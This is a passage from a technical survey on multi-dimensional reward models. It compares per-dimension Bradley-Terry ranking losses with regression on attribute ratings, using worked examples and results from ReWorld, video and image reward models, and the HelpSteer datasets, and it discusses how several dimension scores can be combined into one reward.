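The separate losses add up to 0.914. This is the negative logarithm of 0.401, the probability of all three labels if they are independent given the scores.

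The average of the three differences is 0.5, so the model gives the overall label a probability of 0.622. The remaining 0.378 is the error, and each head gets a third of the correction because each score makes up a third of the average. This moves the brevity head towards favouring A, the longer answer, although the labeller preferred B on brevity. Weighting each separate loss by one third, to match the average, would shrink the separate corrections to 0.040, 0.126 and 0.090 without changing their directions.

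A loss on the average also doesn't depend on which head produced which difference. Differences of 2, 0.5 and −1 have the same average, and therefore the same loss, as −1, 0.5 and 2. A model trained this way can have a head named "brevity" whose scores are unrelated to length.

### ReWorld

*ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the per-dimension loss to train HERO, a reward model for videos of robots handling objects. A generator makes the videos from an image and an instruction such as "pick up the small block". HERO has four heads, which score physical realism, embodiment plausibility (whether the robot could move that way), task completion and visual quality.

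GPT-4o graded about 20,000 videos from the robotics dataset RH20T on each dimension, from 1 to 6, and the researchers turned the grades into about 235,000 labeled pairs. About 195,000 of these are isolated pairs, in which two videos of the same task differ by at least 2 on one dimension and by at most 0.5 on each of the other three. Since GPT-4o had to give whole-number grades, the two videos must have the same grade on each of those three dimensions.

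Each isolated pair has a tag for its target dimension and trains that dimension's head. The mask also requires the grades on that dimension to differ by more than 0.2, which with whole numbers excludes only ties. The weight is

$$W_k = (1 + w_{\text{iso}}) \, |\Delta s_k|$$

where $\Delta s_k$ is the difference between the two grades and $w_{\text{iso}}$ is 1 for isolated pairs and 0 for others. An isolated pair with grades of 6 and 3 thus has a weight of 6, while an ordinary pair one grade apart has a weight of 1. The scaled Bradley-Terry loss treats preference strength in the same way.

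Training the heads separately leaves their scales unrelated. If labels on one dimension favour the same video in a pair 90% of the time, the score difference that minimises the loss is 2.20, compared with 0.405 at 60%. In a plain sum, the more consistent dimension would count more than five times as much, whether or not it matters more. Peng and colleagues therefore add a Bradley-Terry loss on a weighted total of the four scores, with weights of 0.4 for task completion, 0.3 for embodiment, 0.2 for physics and 0.1 for visual quality. In the final loss, the dimension losses have 60% of the weight and the loss on the total has 40%.

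The loss on the total brings back some of the problem in the Everest example, because it pushes every head towards the overall winner. With equal weights on the three Everest dimensions and the same 60/40 split, the brevity head would get a push of 0.161 towards B from its own label and 0.050 towards A from the overall label. The net push of 0.111 is still towards B, but it is less than half the 0.269 that the brevity label would give alone.

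HERO uses InternVideo2, a pretrained video network with about a billion parameters, and its heads are attached to layers at different depths. Peng and colleagues reasoned that early layers retain details of motion and geometry that help detect physical errors, while later layers represent what is happening in the scene. They tested the heads on 300 videos that five experts had annotated.

| Head | Layer it reads | Isolated training pairs | Accuracy |
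|---|---|---|---|
| Physical realism | Block 8 | 55,000 | 79.1% |
| Embodiment plausibility | Block 16 | 50,000 | 87.2% |
| Task completion | Block 32 | 60,000 | 81.3% |
| Visual quality | Final output | 30,000 | 84.6% |

HERO's overall accuracy was 85.3%. It fell to 75.1% without the loss on the total and to 65.4% without the dimension losses. Equal weights in the combined loss gave 81.7%. Removing a single head lowered accuracy by 6.1 points (visual quality) to 15.2 points (task completion). The text also reports a 12.5-point drop when all heads read the final layer, but the ablation table doesn't include this result.

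The version without dimension losses, which fell to 65.4%, is in effect a scalar reward model with a Bradley-Terry loss on its total. The dataset's description assigns only about 40,000 pairs to that loss (20,000 with extreme contrasts and 20,000 with very similar videos), so this version may have learned from about a sixth of the data. The fall may therefore reflect the smaller amount of data as well as the missing dimension labels. A scalar model trained on overall labels for all 235,000 pairs would be a fairer comparison, but the paper does not include one.

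Peng and colleagues then used HERO's weighted total as the reward for training a video generator, Cosmos-2B, with a variant of PPO. The generator's overall score on their own benchmark, which runs from 0 to 100, rose from 54.4 to 61.9. On 10-point scales, embodiment improved most, from 4.2 to 5.6, while physical realism rose from 5.1 to 5.9, task completion rose from 6.1 to 6.5, and visual quality barely changed. Rewarding only physics and embodiment gave an overall score of 49.2, and rewarding only task completion and visual quality gave 51.3, both lower than before reinforcement learning. Weighting all four dimensions equally gave 58.2.

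GPT-4o scored the benchmark outputs and also graded HERO's training videos, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's scoring biases. The 300 expert-annotated videos are independent evidence for the reward model, but they do not test the generator.

### Ranking, ties and ratings on the same videos

ReWorld compares different parts of one ranking loss. Comparing ranking with regression requires both pairwise comparisons and individual scores for the same material. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected both for text-to-video models in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. They generated 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts with 12 models and paired them into 182,000 comparisons. For each pair, human annotators recorded a win, loss or tie on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment (how well the video matches its prompt). They also graded each video from 1 to 5 on each dimension.

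Liu and colleagues trained reward models on growing fractions of the data, some with a Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons and others by regression on the grades. Both kinds improved with more data, but the Bradley-Terry models had the higher average accuracy over the three dimensions throughout. Liu and colleagues explain that annotators can often tell which of two videos is better even when they give both the same grade. The test also favoured models trained on comparisons, because it consisted of comparisons.

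On the full data, they added a tie-aware version of the loss and tested all the models on VideoGen-RewardBench, their benchmark of about 26,500 human-labelled pairs. Their setting corresponds to a threshold of $\kappa = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$ in the earlier notation for ties, so two videos with equal scores have a two-thirds chance of a tie. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without ties, then accuracy with ties.

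| Loss | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 73.61 / 54.23 | 65.56 / 61.16 | 70.95 / 52.60 |
| Bradley-Terry | 77.10 / 52.33 | 73.50 / 59.43 | 71.62 / 53.06 |
| Tie-aware | 76.31 / 60.52 | 72.40 / 64.64 | 72.12 / 53.55 |
| Tie-aware, separate tokens | 75.66 / 59.68 | 74.70 / 66.03 | 72.20 / 53.80 |

When one video is clearly better, plain Bradley-Terry training beats regression on every dimension, by almost 8 points on motion quality but by less than 1 point on text alignment. When the test includes ties, regression does better on visual and motion quality. The plain Bradley-Terry model is trained without ties and often gives tied videos quite different scores. Its 59.43% on motion quality is hardly better than the 59.07% from random scores, probably because so many motion labels are ties that calling every pair a tie works almost as well. The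 tie-aware loss scores 8 points higher than the plain loss on visual quality and 5 points higher on motion quality when the test includes ties, but about 1 point lower on each when it excludes them.

The last row shows the effect of changing the network while keeping the same loss. In the usual design, every head reads the vector at the end of the input, after both the video and the prompt. The same video can then get a different visual-quality score when its prompt changes, which Liu and colleagues call context leakage. They inserted two special tokens between the video and the prompt, one for visual quality and one for motion, and a third after the prompt for text alignment. The first two tokens can attend only to the video. A single linear layer converts all three into scores, so the dimensions have separate representations but share a head, the reverse of the usual design. The change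 raised accuracy on motion quality by 2.3 points with ties excluded and lowered it slightly on visual quality.

Separate scores let users choose how much weight each dimension gets when they generate a video. When a smaller version of the reward model steered generation towards text alignment alone, the videos beat the unsteered model's on text alignment 70.42% of the time. When the weight was split between visual and motion quality instead, the win rate for text alignment fell to 26.65%, while the win rate for motion quality reached 93.23%. These win rates were calculated from the full reward model's scores, so they show that the weights control those scores, but not whether viewers would agree with them.

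A reward model can reach high accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench without scoring each dimension separately. Cheng and colleagues report that their single-score model, trained with a tie-aware loss, was 11.0% more accurate on this benchmark than earlier pixel-based reward models. The models also differ in their backbones and training pairs, so the result does not isolate the effect of the loss.

### One model that takes the dimension as input

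A separate head for each dimension fixes the list of dimensions before training. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead specifies the dimension in the model's input. Its Multi-dimensional Preference Score builds on CLIP, a network that relates images to text. The model takes an image, its prompt and words that describe the dimension, such as "light", "color" and "clarity" for aesthetics. It compares these words with the words of the prompt and blocks the image features from attending to prompt words that have little to do with the dimension. The same network therefore gives separate scores for aesthetics and semantic alignment, the match between image and prompt.

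The training data contain 918,315 pairs of images from nine generators. Annotators graded both images in each pair from 1 to 5 on four dimensions: aesthetics, detail quality, semantic alignment and an overall assessment. For each dimension, the researchers converted each annotator's two grades to 1 if the first image did better, 0 if the second did, or 0.5 for a tie, then averaged the results from three annotators. If two annotators prefer the first image and one gives a tie, the label is 0.833. A Bradley-Terry loss can use this label directly as the share $s_k$, and the loss is then lowest at a score difference of 1.61.

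The paper argues against training a separate model for each dimension because a new dimension would need new data and another training run, and a model trained on one preference often does worse on others. It reports higher accuracy than earlier scoring methods on three datasets. Those methods use different data and architectures, so the gain does not show how much the dimension labels alone help.

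### Heads that become near copies

Dimension labels tend to agree. A correct answer is often also clear, and a video with impossible physics may also look bad. If the correctness and clarity labels favour the same answer in 90% of pairs, a clarity head that copies a perfectly accurate correctness head will be right on 90% of pairs. The heads also share the same input representation, and when the labels agree, training pushes both heads in the same direction. High accuracy on each dimension is therefore weak evidence that the heads have learned different things. A better test uses only the pairs on which the two labels disagree, because a copy would be wrong on all of them.

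The isolated pairs in ReWorld address this problem. If the visual-quality head copied the physics head, it would give nearly equal scores to two videos that differ only in visual quality. The loss on that pair would be about 0.693, so training would push the head to find some other feature. Peng and colleagues did not train a version without isolated pairs or report how strongly the four scores correlate, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

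However, selecting only isolated pairs excludes trade-offs, such as the Everest pair, where one answer wins on correctness and the other on brevity. Trade-offs are just as useful for separating heads, and they are the cases where a reward profile matters most. The mask also discards information about ties. The two videos in an isolated physics pair look equally good, and a tie-aware loss could use this to pull their visual scores together.

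Liu and colleagues use separate tokens that prevent the prompt from affecting the visual and motion scores but do not separate those two scores from each other. The experiment found mixed results for accuracy and did not measure how similar the scores were.

### Conflicts in the shared layers

Training two heads can also produce opposing updates to the layers they share. Suppose the representation has two numbers, the correctness head has weights (1, 0), and the brevity head has weights (0.6, 0.8). In the Everest example, the correctness label has an error of 0.119 and moves A's representation by (0.119, 0), where this and all later changes are multiplied by the learning rate. The brevity label favours B and has an error of 0.269, so it moves A's representation by (−0.161, −0.215). The total change is (−0.042, −0.215), which lowers A's correctness score by 0.042 even though the labeller judged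 A more correct. The update to the correctness head's own weights works in the other direction.

PCGrad, a method for training on several objectives, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In this example, the combined movement becomes (0.076, −0.272). A's correctness score now rises by 0.076 and its brevity score falls by 0.172, which matches the labels. PCGrad computes a separate gradient through the shared layers for each dimension, while ordinary training computes only one, for the summed loss.

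Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026), in *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, tested two ways of balancing five dimensions in a video reward model with an 8-billion-parameter backbone. The model learned attribute ratings by regression, so the results bear only indirectly on ranking losses. Neither method improved on equal weights on average. With equal weights, the average rank correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings, multiplied by 100, was 68.26. It was 68.21 with uncertainty weighting, which adjusts each dimension's weight during training, and 67.97 with random weights. They could not report a result for PCGrad, which uses more memory than these methods, because it exceeded their GPU memory.

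Peng and colleagues avoided the conflict by keeping the backbone's weights fixed. Only the heads learned, so one dimension's label could affect another head only through the loss on the total. The fixed weights, not the masks in ReWorld, therefore protected the shared layers. However, a fixed backbone can't learn features that its pretraining missed, and the paper does not compare it with a trainable one. Training a separate network for each dimension also removes the conflict, but scoring an answer then requires running one network per dimension.

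### Rare dimensions and unreliable labels

Suppose a dataset has 9,800 correctness labels and 200 safety labels. If the developer adds up all the terms and divides by 10,000, safety contributes 2% of the labels in the loss. The safety head still gets no updates from correctness labels, but the shared layers adapt almost entirely to correctness. Averaging each dimension over its own labels gives both an equal share:

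$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \frac{\sum_i m_{ik} \, \ell_{ik}}{\sum_i m_{ik}}$$

Here $\ell_{ik}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of pair $i$ on dimension $k$. Each safety label, including any mistaken one, now counts as much as 49 correctness labels. The model may then memorise the 200 safety pairs instead of learning what they have in common.

None of these experiments tests a remedy for rare dimensions under a ranking loss. ReWorld has only a mild imbalance, with twice as many isolated pairs for task completion as for visual quality, and its visual-quality head was still the more accurate of the two. Its backbone was fixed, so training on the larger dimensions could not change the shared features at the expense of visual quality.

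Wang and colleagues studied the related problem that a video can have a reliable rating on one dimension and a doubtful one on another. For each video and dimension, they approximated self-influence using the size of the gradient that the rating produces on that dimension's head. A large value means the rating conflicts with what the model has learned, either because the rating is wrong or the video is hard to judge. Self-influence on visual quality had almost no correlation with self-influence on the amount of motion, so a filter based on the total loss would discard good ratings along with bad ones.

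One method for handling doubtful ratings lowers their weight on the affected dimension only. The other removes a video if its self-influence is among the highest on any dimension. The average correlation rose from 68.26 to 69.38 with reweighting and to 69.57 with removal. On the weakest dimension, the match between text and video, it rose from 50.61 to 52.49 with reweighting and to 51.58 with removal. These gains are small, and they again come from regression.

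The same measure applies to ranking. For a linear head and a Bradley-Terry loss, the squared size of the gradient before weighting is $e_k^2 \, \lVert h_A - h_B \rVert^2$. If the model scores B above A by 3 on correctness but the label ranks A higher, $e_k$ is 0.953, and the squared gradient is 64 times that of the correctness label in the Everest example, provided the representations are equally far apart. Lowering the weight of such pairs would protect a rare dimension from mistaken labels, but it would also reduce the influence of the pairs from which the head can learn the most.

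### Language models

The two video systems, ReWorld and the one by Liu and colleagues, are the clearest examples of the per-dimension loss. The text-to-image system also learns from preferences on separate dimensions. Comparable work on language models usually has data on several qualities but applies the ranking loss to a single score.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) pools Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to train a reward model with one head. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) uses the same setup to study how the two aims interact inside the network. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) has ratings on several attributes, but it fits them with squared error and uses the Bradley-Terry loss only for a scalar reward. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains a scalar reward model on a 70-billion-parameter Llama with the scaled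 Bradley-Terry loss.

Both video papers discussed here use the per-dimension loss and none of the four language-model papers do, but six papers are too few to estimate how common the method is in either field. Siththaranjan and colleagues came close with separate helpfulness and harmlessness models, which together minimise the per-dimension loss but share no layers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason the fields differ is that a single reward often suffices for language, while a video can look sharp but move badly and ignore its prompt. A shortage of labels is a less convincing explanation, because any dataset that rates two answers to the same prompt on several attributes also supplies labels for each dimension, as the robot-video and text-to-image datasets show. If two answers are rated 4 and 1 for correctness and 1 and 4 for brevity, the correctness label favors the first answer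 and the brevity label favors the second. Converting ratings to labels loses the size of each difference unless the developer keeps it as a weight, and equal ratings produce a tie that the plain Bradley-Terry loss cannot use.

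## Attribute ratings and the comparison on matched data

A developer who has attribute ratings can use regression to train the reward model to predict them directly, instead of turning them into labels. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* that models trained this way have topped the RewardBench leaderboard at several points. It is hard to tell whether these results come from the ratings, the loss or the base models, because few datasets have both ratings and comparisons for the same answers.

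### Fitting scores to ratings

The network can be the same as for separate ranking losses, with one head per attribute. Let $r_k$ be the model's score for an answer on attribute $k$, and let $g_k$ be the rater's grade. The loss for one answer is the mean squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_k - g_k)^2$$

Answer A in the Everest example has grades of 4 for correctness and 1 for brevity. If the model scores it 3.2 and 1.5, the errors are −0.8 and 0.5, and the loss is 0.445. Training raises the correctness score and lowers the brevity score, each in proportion to its error, and stops changing them once they equal the grades. The calculation does not use answer B. A Bradley-Terry loss on the same pair would keep pushing the two correctness scores apart, since its gradient never reaches zero.

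A little algebra shows how the two losses are related. Let $a$ be the error in A's score on one attribute and $b$ the error in B's. Their squared errors add up to

$$a^2 + b^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b)^2$$

The term with $a - b$ measures the error in the gap between the two answers' scores, and the term with $a + b$ measures the error that both scores share. If the model scores both answers 1 point too high, the gap is right and the whole loss of 2 comes from the shared error. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap.

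Regression therefore uses part of its training signal to get the level of the scores right, which sometimes makes their order worse. Suppose two answers have grades of 3 and 2. Scores of 2.4 and 2.6 put them in the wrong order, with squared errors that add up to 0.72. Scores of 4 and 3 put them in the right order, but the squared errors add up to 2. The first pair of scores has the lower regression loss, although best-of-n sampling with those scores would return the worse answer.

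Ratings also depend on how each rater uses the scale. If one rater grades everything a point higher than another, regression treats that point as a difference in quality between the answers each of them graded. A rater who compares two answers applies the same standard to both, so strictness cancels out. Averaging several raters' grades reduces the problem, but it hides disagreement much as a scalar ranking loss does. Squared error is lowest at the mean grade, so an answer gets a score of 2 whether all the raters grade it 2 or half grade it 4 and half grade it 0.

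### What the scores mean

A regression score can be interpreted on its own. On the helpfulness scale in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful, and the regression models' scores typically stay between 0 and 4. The paper calls these scores well calibrated. Bai and colleagues used the term differently, to describe predicted probabilities. A Bradley-Terry model can be well calibrated in that sense even though its raw scores have no meaning by themselves.

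The best Bradley-Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave answers in RewardBench scores from −33.50 to 2.654. A score of −15 was equally likely to belong to a chosen answer or a rejected one. Training started from a regression model whose scores ran from about 0 to 4, and the ranking loss did not constrain scores to that range. Later extrapolating the weights may have widened the range further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should evaluate a comparison-trained reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream behaviour, and should not read its raw score as an absolute utility.

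The difference matters most when a developer filters training data. With a regression model, the developer can keep every answer that scores above 3 for helpfulness, even if that means keeping all ten answers to one prompt and none to another. With a Bradley-Terry model, the developer can pick the best of the ten but can't tell whether it is good. A regression model with several heads can also show an answer's attributes, for example that it is long but simple. Both kinds of model are equally fast, using about as much computation as a language model uses to generate one token.

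### Equal grades and consistent preferences

*HelpSteer2-Preference* adds comparisons to HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. Annotators first graded both answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which answer was better overall, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie.

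Overall preferences mostly agreed with helpfulness grades. The correlation between the overall preference and the difference in helpfulness grades was 0.90, and 93.4% of the strongest preferences came with a difference of 3 or 4 points. However, when two answers had the same helpfulness grade, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence that ranking separates answers more finely than a five-point scale does.

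According to the published percentages, the second answer had the higher helpfulness grade in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, which leaves about 27% with equal grades. Pairs that only the ranking separates therefore make up about 12% of the dataset. In another 7.4%, the grades differ but the overall preference averages out to none, probably because annotators disagreed. On balance, the ratings are coarser than the ranking.

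The 45.5% figure comes from comparing overall preferences with grades for helpfulness alone, so finer judgements of helpfulness may not account for all of it. Under the guidelines, annotators were to prioritise instruction following, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to choose the shorter answer if two were tied in every other respect. They could therefore consistently prefer one of two equally helpful answers because it was shorter, and the verbosity grades might already record that difference in length. The paper does not report how many of these pairs also have equal grades on the other four attributes, a number that would show how much information the full set of ratings misses.

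The guidelines also told annotators how to handle trade-offs in the overall label. If only one answer was correct, they were to mark it as much better. Answer A in the Everest example would therefore win by the largest possible margin, however much a user might value B's brevity. Annotators' written reasons show which qualities mattered in practice. A language model classified 77.5% of these reasons as discussing helpfulness and 61.4% as discussing correctness, compared with 30.3% for coherence, 23.6% for verbosity and 8.0% for complexity.

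### Ratings against overall rankings

In 2024, the researchers used this data to compare regression with Bradley-Terry training, in what they describe as the first head-to-head comparison on adequately matched data. All their models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They trained one regression model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. They trained the Bradley-Terry models, which give a single score, on the overall labels, using the plain loss or the margin and scaled forms that account for preference strength. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, where the overall figure is the average of the four categories.

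| Training | Overall | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
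| Helpfulness regression, then plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with weight extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch are only 0.3 points apart. The researchers conclude that the choice between ratings and rankings matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels, which for rankings includes the strength of each preference. They also trained models to write a comparison of the two answers before naming the better one. These models scored 88.1, while those trained to name the better answer without an explanation scored 90.0.

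Combining regression with Bradley-Terry training did better than either alone. The helpfulness regression model scored 93.0, and further training with the scaled loss raised this to 93.7, while the plain and margin losses gave no improvement. To test whether the gain came from the new labels or the change of loss, the researchers repeated the second stage with pairs made from the original ratings. This scored 92.9, so the gain seems to depend on information in the real comparisons. Reversing the two stages lowered the score to 92.2. The researchers suggest that the Bradley-Terry model's very negative scores caused large errors when regression began, since the targets lay between 0 and 4.

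The model in the last row also uses weight extrapolation, which moves the network's weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them. The researchers tried 28 step sizes and chose a factor of 1.52. This model scored 94.1 and ranked first among more than 140 reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

Most of these gaps are too small to rank the methods. RewardBench has 2,985 items. If each counted equally, a 93% score would have a sampling standard error of about 0.5 points, although comparing two models on the same items is somewhat more precise. The researchers also evaluated up to four checkpoints from each training run on RewardBench and reported the best score. After submitting the paper, they learned that 42 of their prompts overlapped with the benchmark. Removing these prompts lowered the combined model's score from 93.7 to 93.3.

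The two datasets were not exactly matched. The Bradley-Terry models were trained on 6,766 pairs, because the researchers had discarded pairs without a clear preference, while the regression models could also use the answers in those pairs. This may have helped the regression models, which had more data, or the Bradley-Terry models, which had cleaner data. One of the filters removed pairs with widely differing judgements, and dropping it lowered the combined model's score by a point.

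### What the benchmark could not reward

RewardBench tests only whether a model picks the better answer overall, so the researchers combined the five-attribute model's ratings in a weighted sum. They searched for the best weights on RewardBench itself, trying values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each attribute, or about four million combinations. The best combination scored 92.4, below the 93.0 of the model trained only on helpfulness, even though its weights were tuned on the test. One of the combinations puts all the weight on helpfulness, so the five-attribute model's helpfulness head cannot have scored above 92.4 alone. Learning the other four attributes therefore did not make that head better at picking the better answer overall.

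This provides little evidence of how well the model had learned the other attributes. Correctly identifying the more verbose of two answers raises its accuracy only when verbosity helps to predict the overall winner. Its advantage would show on a test of which answer is more complex or more coherent, or in an application whose developer changes the weights later, but the paper includes no such test.

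The comparison also does not cover the per-dimension ranking loss. It compares attribute ratings fitted by regression with overall labels fitted by a scalar ranking loss, so both the kind of label and the number of dimensions differ. The helpfulness-only model removes the difference in dimensions, but no model in the study has five heads that each learn from comparisons. The HelpSteer2 grades could supply the labels for such a model, though not equally well for every attribute. The average coherence grade is 3.64 out of 4, so many pairs would tie on coherence.

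The closest evidence comes from a different training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model. The researchers ran it once with the real comparisons and once with pairs made from the differences in helpfulness grades. The policy trained on real comparisons scored 52.8 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with a language model as judge, and 40.4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a correction for length. The policy trained on converted grades scored 47.7 and 32.6. This is a reason for caution about dimension labels derived from grades, although neither policy beat the starting model's 55.7 on Arena Hard.

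### The same data on smaller models

Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the comparison on 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They trained each model both by regression on the five HelpSteer2 attributes and with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on the overall labels, trying ten learning rates per method. They also set the attribute weights using validation pairs rather than RewardBench, which makes their test cleaner than the 2024 comparison.

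Regression scored higher than Bradley-Terry with 37 of the 40 models, and its average lead over the full set was 13 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 83.2 with regression and 68.7 with Bradley-Terry. Ahrabian and colleagues report more overfitting and instability in Bradley-Terry training. They also write that the gap is much smaller for stronger base models and might close at 70 billion parameters, which would agree with the 2024 result.

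Their own results do not show that trend. The gap averages 5 points for models below 2 billion parameters and 16 points for models of 6 billion or more. It is largest for the biggest model, Falcon3-10B-Instruct, which scored 85.9 with regression and 57.7 with Bradley-Terry. One of the two strong models they cite, gemma-2-9b-it, has a gap of 15.8. If the methods do perform equally well at 70 billion parameters, a steady narrowing of the gap does not explain it.

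Some of the Bradley-Terry runs probably learned little. With Bradley-Terry training, Falcon3-7B-Instruct scored 50.6% on ordinary chat, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 96.6% with regression. Bradley-Terry training can do far better at this size. Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, trained on different data, reached 90.6% on RewardBench. The runs may have done poorly partly because they had less supervision. HelpSteer2 supplies about 100,000 grades, while the plain Bradley-Terry loss receives one choice for each of fewer than 7,000 pairs. The study did not try the scaled loss, but that loss would be unlikely to close a 13-point gap, since it gained only 1.2 points over the plain loss in 2024. These results favour regression when comparisons are scarce and the base model is small, but they do not show that ratings contain more information about which answer people prefer.

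### HelpSteer3-Preference and later work

NVIDIA's next dataset is larger, with 40,476 pairs that cover science, programming and 13 natural languages besides English. Its annotators rated overall preference on the same scale and briefly justified their ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes no attribute ratings, so the comparison cannot be repeated on this dataset. The researchers trained scalar models with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss and generative models that write a critique before giving a score, but no regression model.

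They also stopped using RewardBench. The best models had passed 95%, and the benchmark contained clues unrelated to quality. In its mathematics items, for example, right and wrong answers presented the final result in different formats. Ahrabian and colleagues had asked annotators to check 50 of the items their best models most often got wrong, and the annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels on 98%. But correct labels do not rule out such clues, because a model can learn to recognise the format.

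The 2024 model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench scored only 70.7 on RM-Bench. In the hardest condition, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, it scored 48.0, slightly below chance. A model trained on the same comparisons with the scaled loss, but from the newer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, scored 77.3 overall. The two models can't be compared directly because their base models differ, but the 6.6-point gap is several times larger than any difference between losses in the 2024 study.

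Style affected the model trained on the new dataset's English general, science and programming pairs more than the model trained on its multilingual pairs. When both answers were concise, each model picked the right one about 85% of the time. When only the wrong answer was long, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model and 78.3% for the multilingual model.

The multilingual model was more accurate than the English model on RM-Bench (82.4% against 79.9%), but training with it produced a weaker policy. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with each reward model, using a method that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward of the other samples. The policy's Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English model, 80.7 with the 2024 model and 69.8 with the multilingual model. The Arena Hard judge is a language model and may score longer answers higher,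 as the English model does. Still, even a large lead on a reward-model benchmark did not predict which reward model would produce the better policy.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proves that a model that gives each answer a probability distribution over quality reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula under specific assumptions about those distributions. The proof covers the form of the model, not whether ratings or comparisons are the better labels to collect.

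## Turning several dimension scores into one reward

Best-of-n sampling must return one answer, and PPO and GRPO need one number for each answer. The dimension scores alone determine the best answer only when one answer scores at least as high as all the others on every dimension. Otherwise, the system needs an aggregation rule, which sets how much of one quality to give up for a gain in another.

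Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 on correctness and brevity. Answer A scores 0.9 on correctness and 0.2 on brevity, while answer B scores 0.6 and 0.9. The simplest way to combine the two scores into one reward is to multiply each by a fixed weight and add the results.

| Weight on correctness | Weight on brevity | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
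| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

The profiles are the same in every row, but A wins in the first and B in the last.

Fixed weights also make the trade-off between dimensions constant. With weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for brevity, losing 0.1 of correctness lowers the reward as much as losing 0.4 of brevity, whether the answer is nearly perfect or nearly useless. This rules out some reasonable choices. A third answer, C, with the profile (0.7, 0.5), is more correct than B and shorter than A, but no fixed weights rank it first. It beats A only if the weight on correctness is below 0.6, and it beats B only if that weight is above 0.8. A rule that picks the shortest answer with a correctness score of at least 0.65 would choose C.

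### The scale problem

The example assumes that 0.1 means a comparable amount on both dimensions. Separate Bradley-Terry losses don't ensure this because, as with ReWorld's heads, more consistent labels produce larger score differences. Suppose 70% of correctness labels favour A, while 95% of brevity labels favour B because length is easy to judge. The losses are lowest when A leads by 0.847 on correctness and B leads by 2.944 on brevity, so an unweighted sum puts B ahead by 2.10. If the developer sets weights of 0.8 and 0.2, intending correctness to count four times as much, correctness contributes 0.678 in A's favour and brevity contributes 0.589 in B's, so A leads by only 0.09.

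Label consistency is a poor measure of a dimension's importance. People may agree about length because it is obvious and disagree about correctness because checking it takes expertise. When labels are unanimous, the difference in scores also depends on how long training lasts.

A common remedy is to divide each head's scores by their standard deviation over a reference set of answers, but the result depends on the reference set. A safety head might have a standard deviation of 0.2 on everyday prompts and 2 on prompts about weapons. Dividing by 0.2 makes a small difference in safety scores count as much as a typical difference in correctness, while dividing by 2 makes it count a tenth as much.

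Another remedy is to pass every score through the logistic function, which confines it to the range from 0 to 1. But the result depends on each head's zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix. Scores of 2 and 1 become 0.881 and 0.731, a difference of 0.150. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the ranking loss unchanged but shrinks the difference between the transformed scores to 0.0016, so an arbitrary constant can change a dimension's influence almost a hundredfold.

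Even knowing the scales perfectly may not help. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied scores from a language model that judges whether an answer meets each of several criteria. Adding up these scores raises the same difficulty as adding up Bradley-Terry scores. For each criterion, they measured the gain, the average score of answers that meet the criterion minus the average score of answers that do not. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22.0, with a standard deviation of about 9.3, so equal weights gave the criteria unequal influence.

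The imbalance can reverse a ranking. Suppose three criteria have gains of 30, 6 and 6. An answer that meets only the first scores 30, while an answer that meets the other two scores 12 and ranks lower, even though it meets more criteria.

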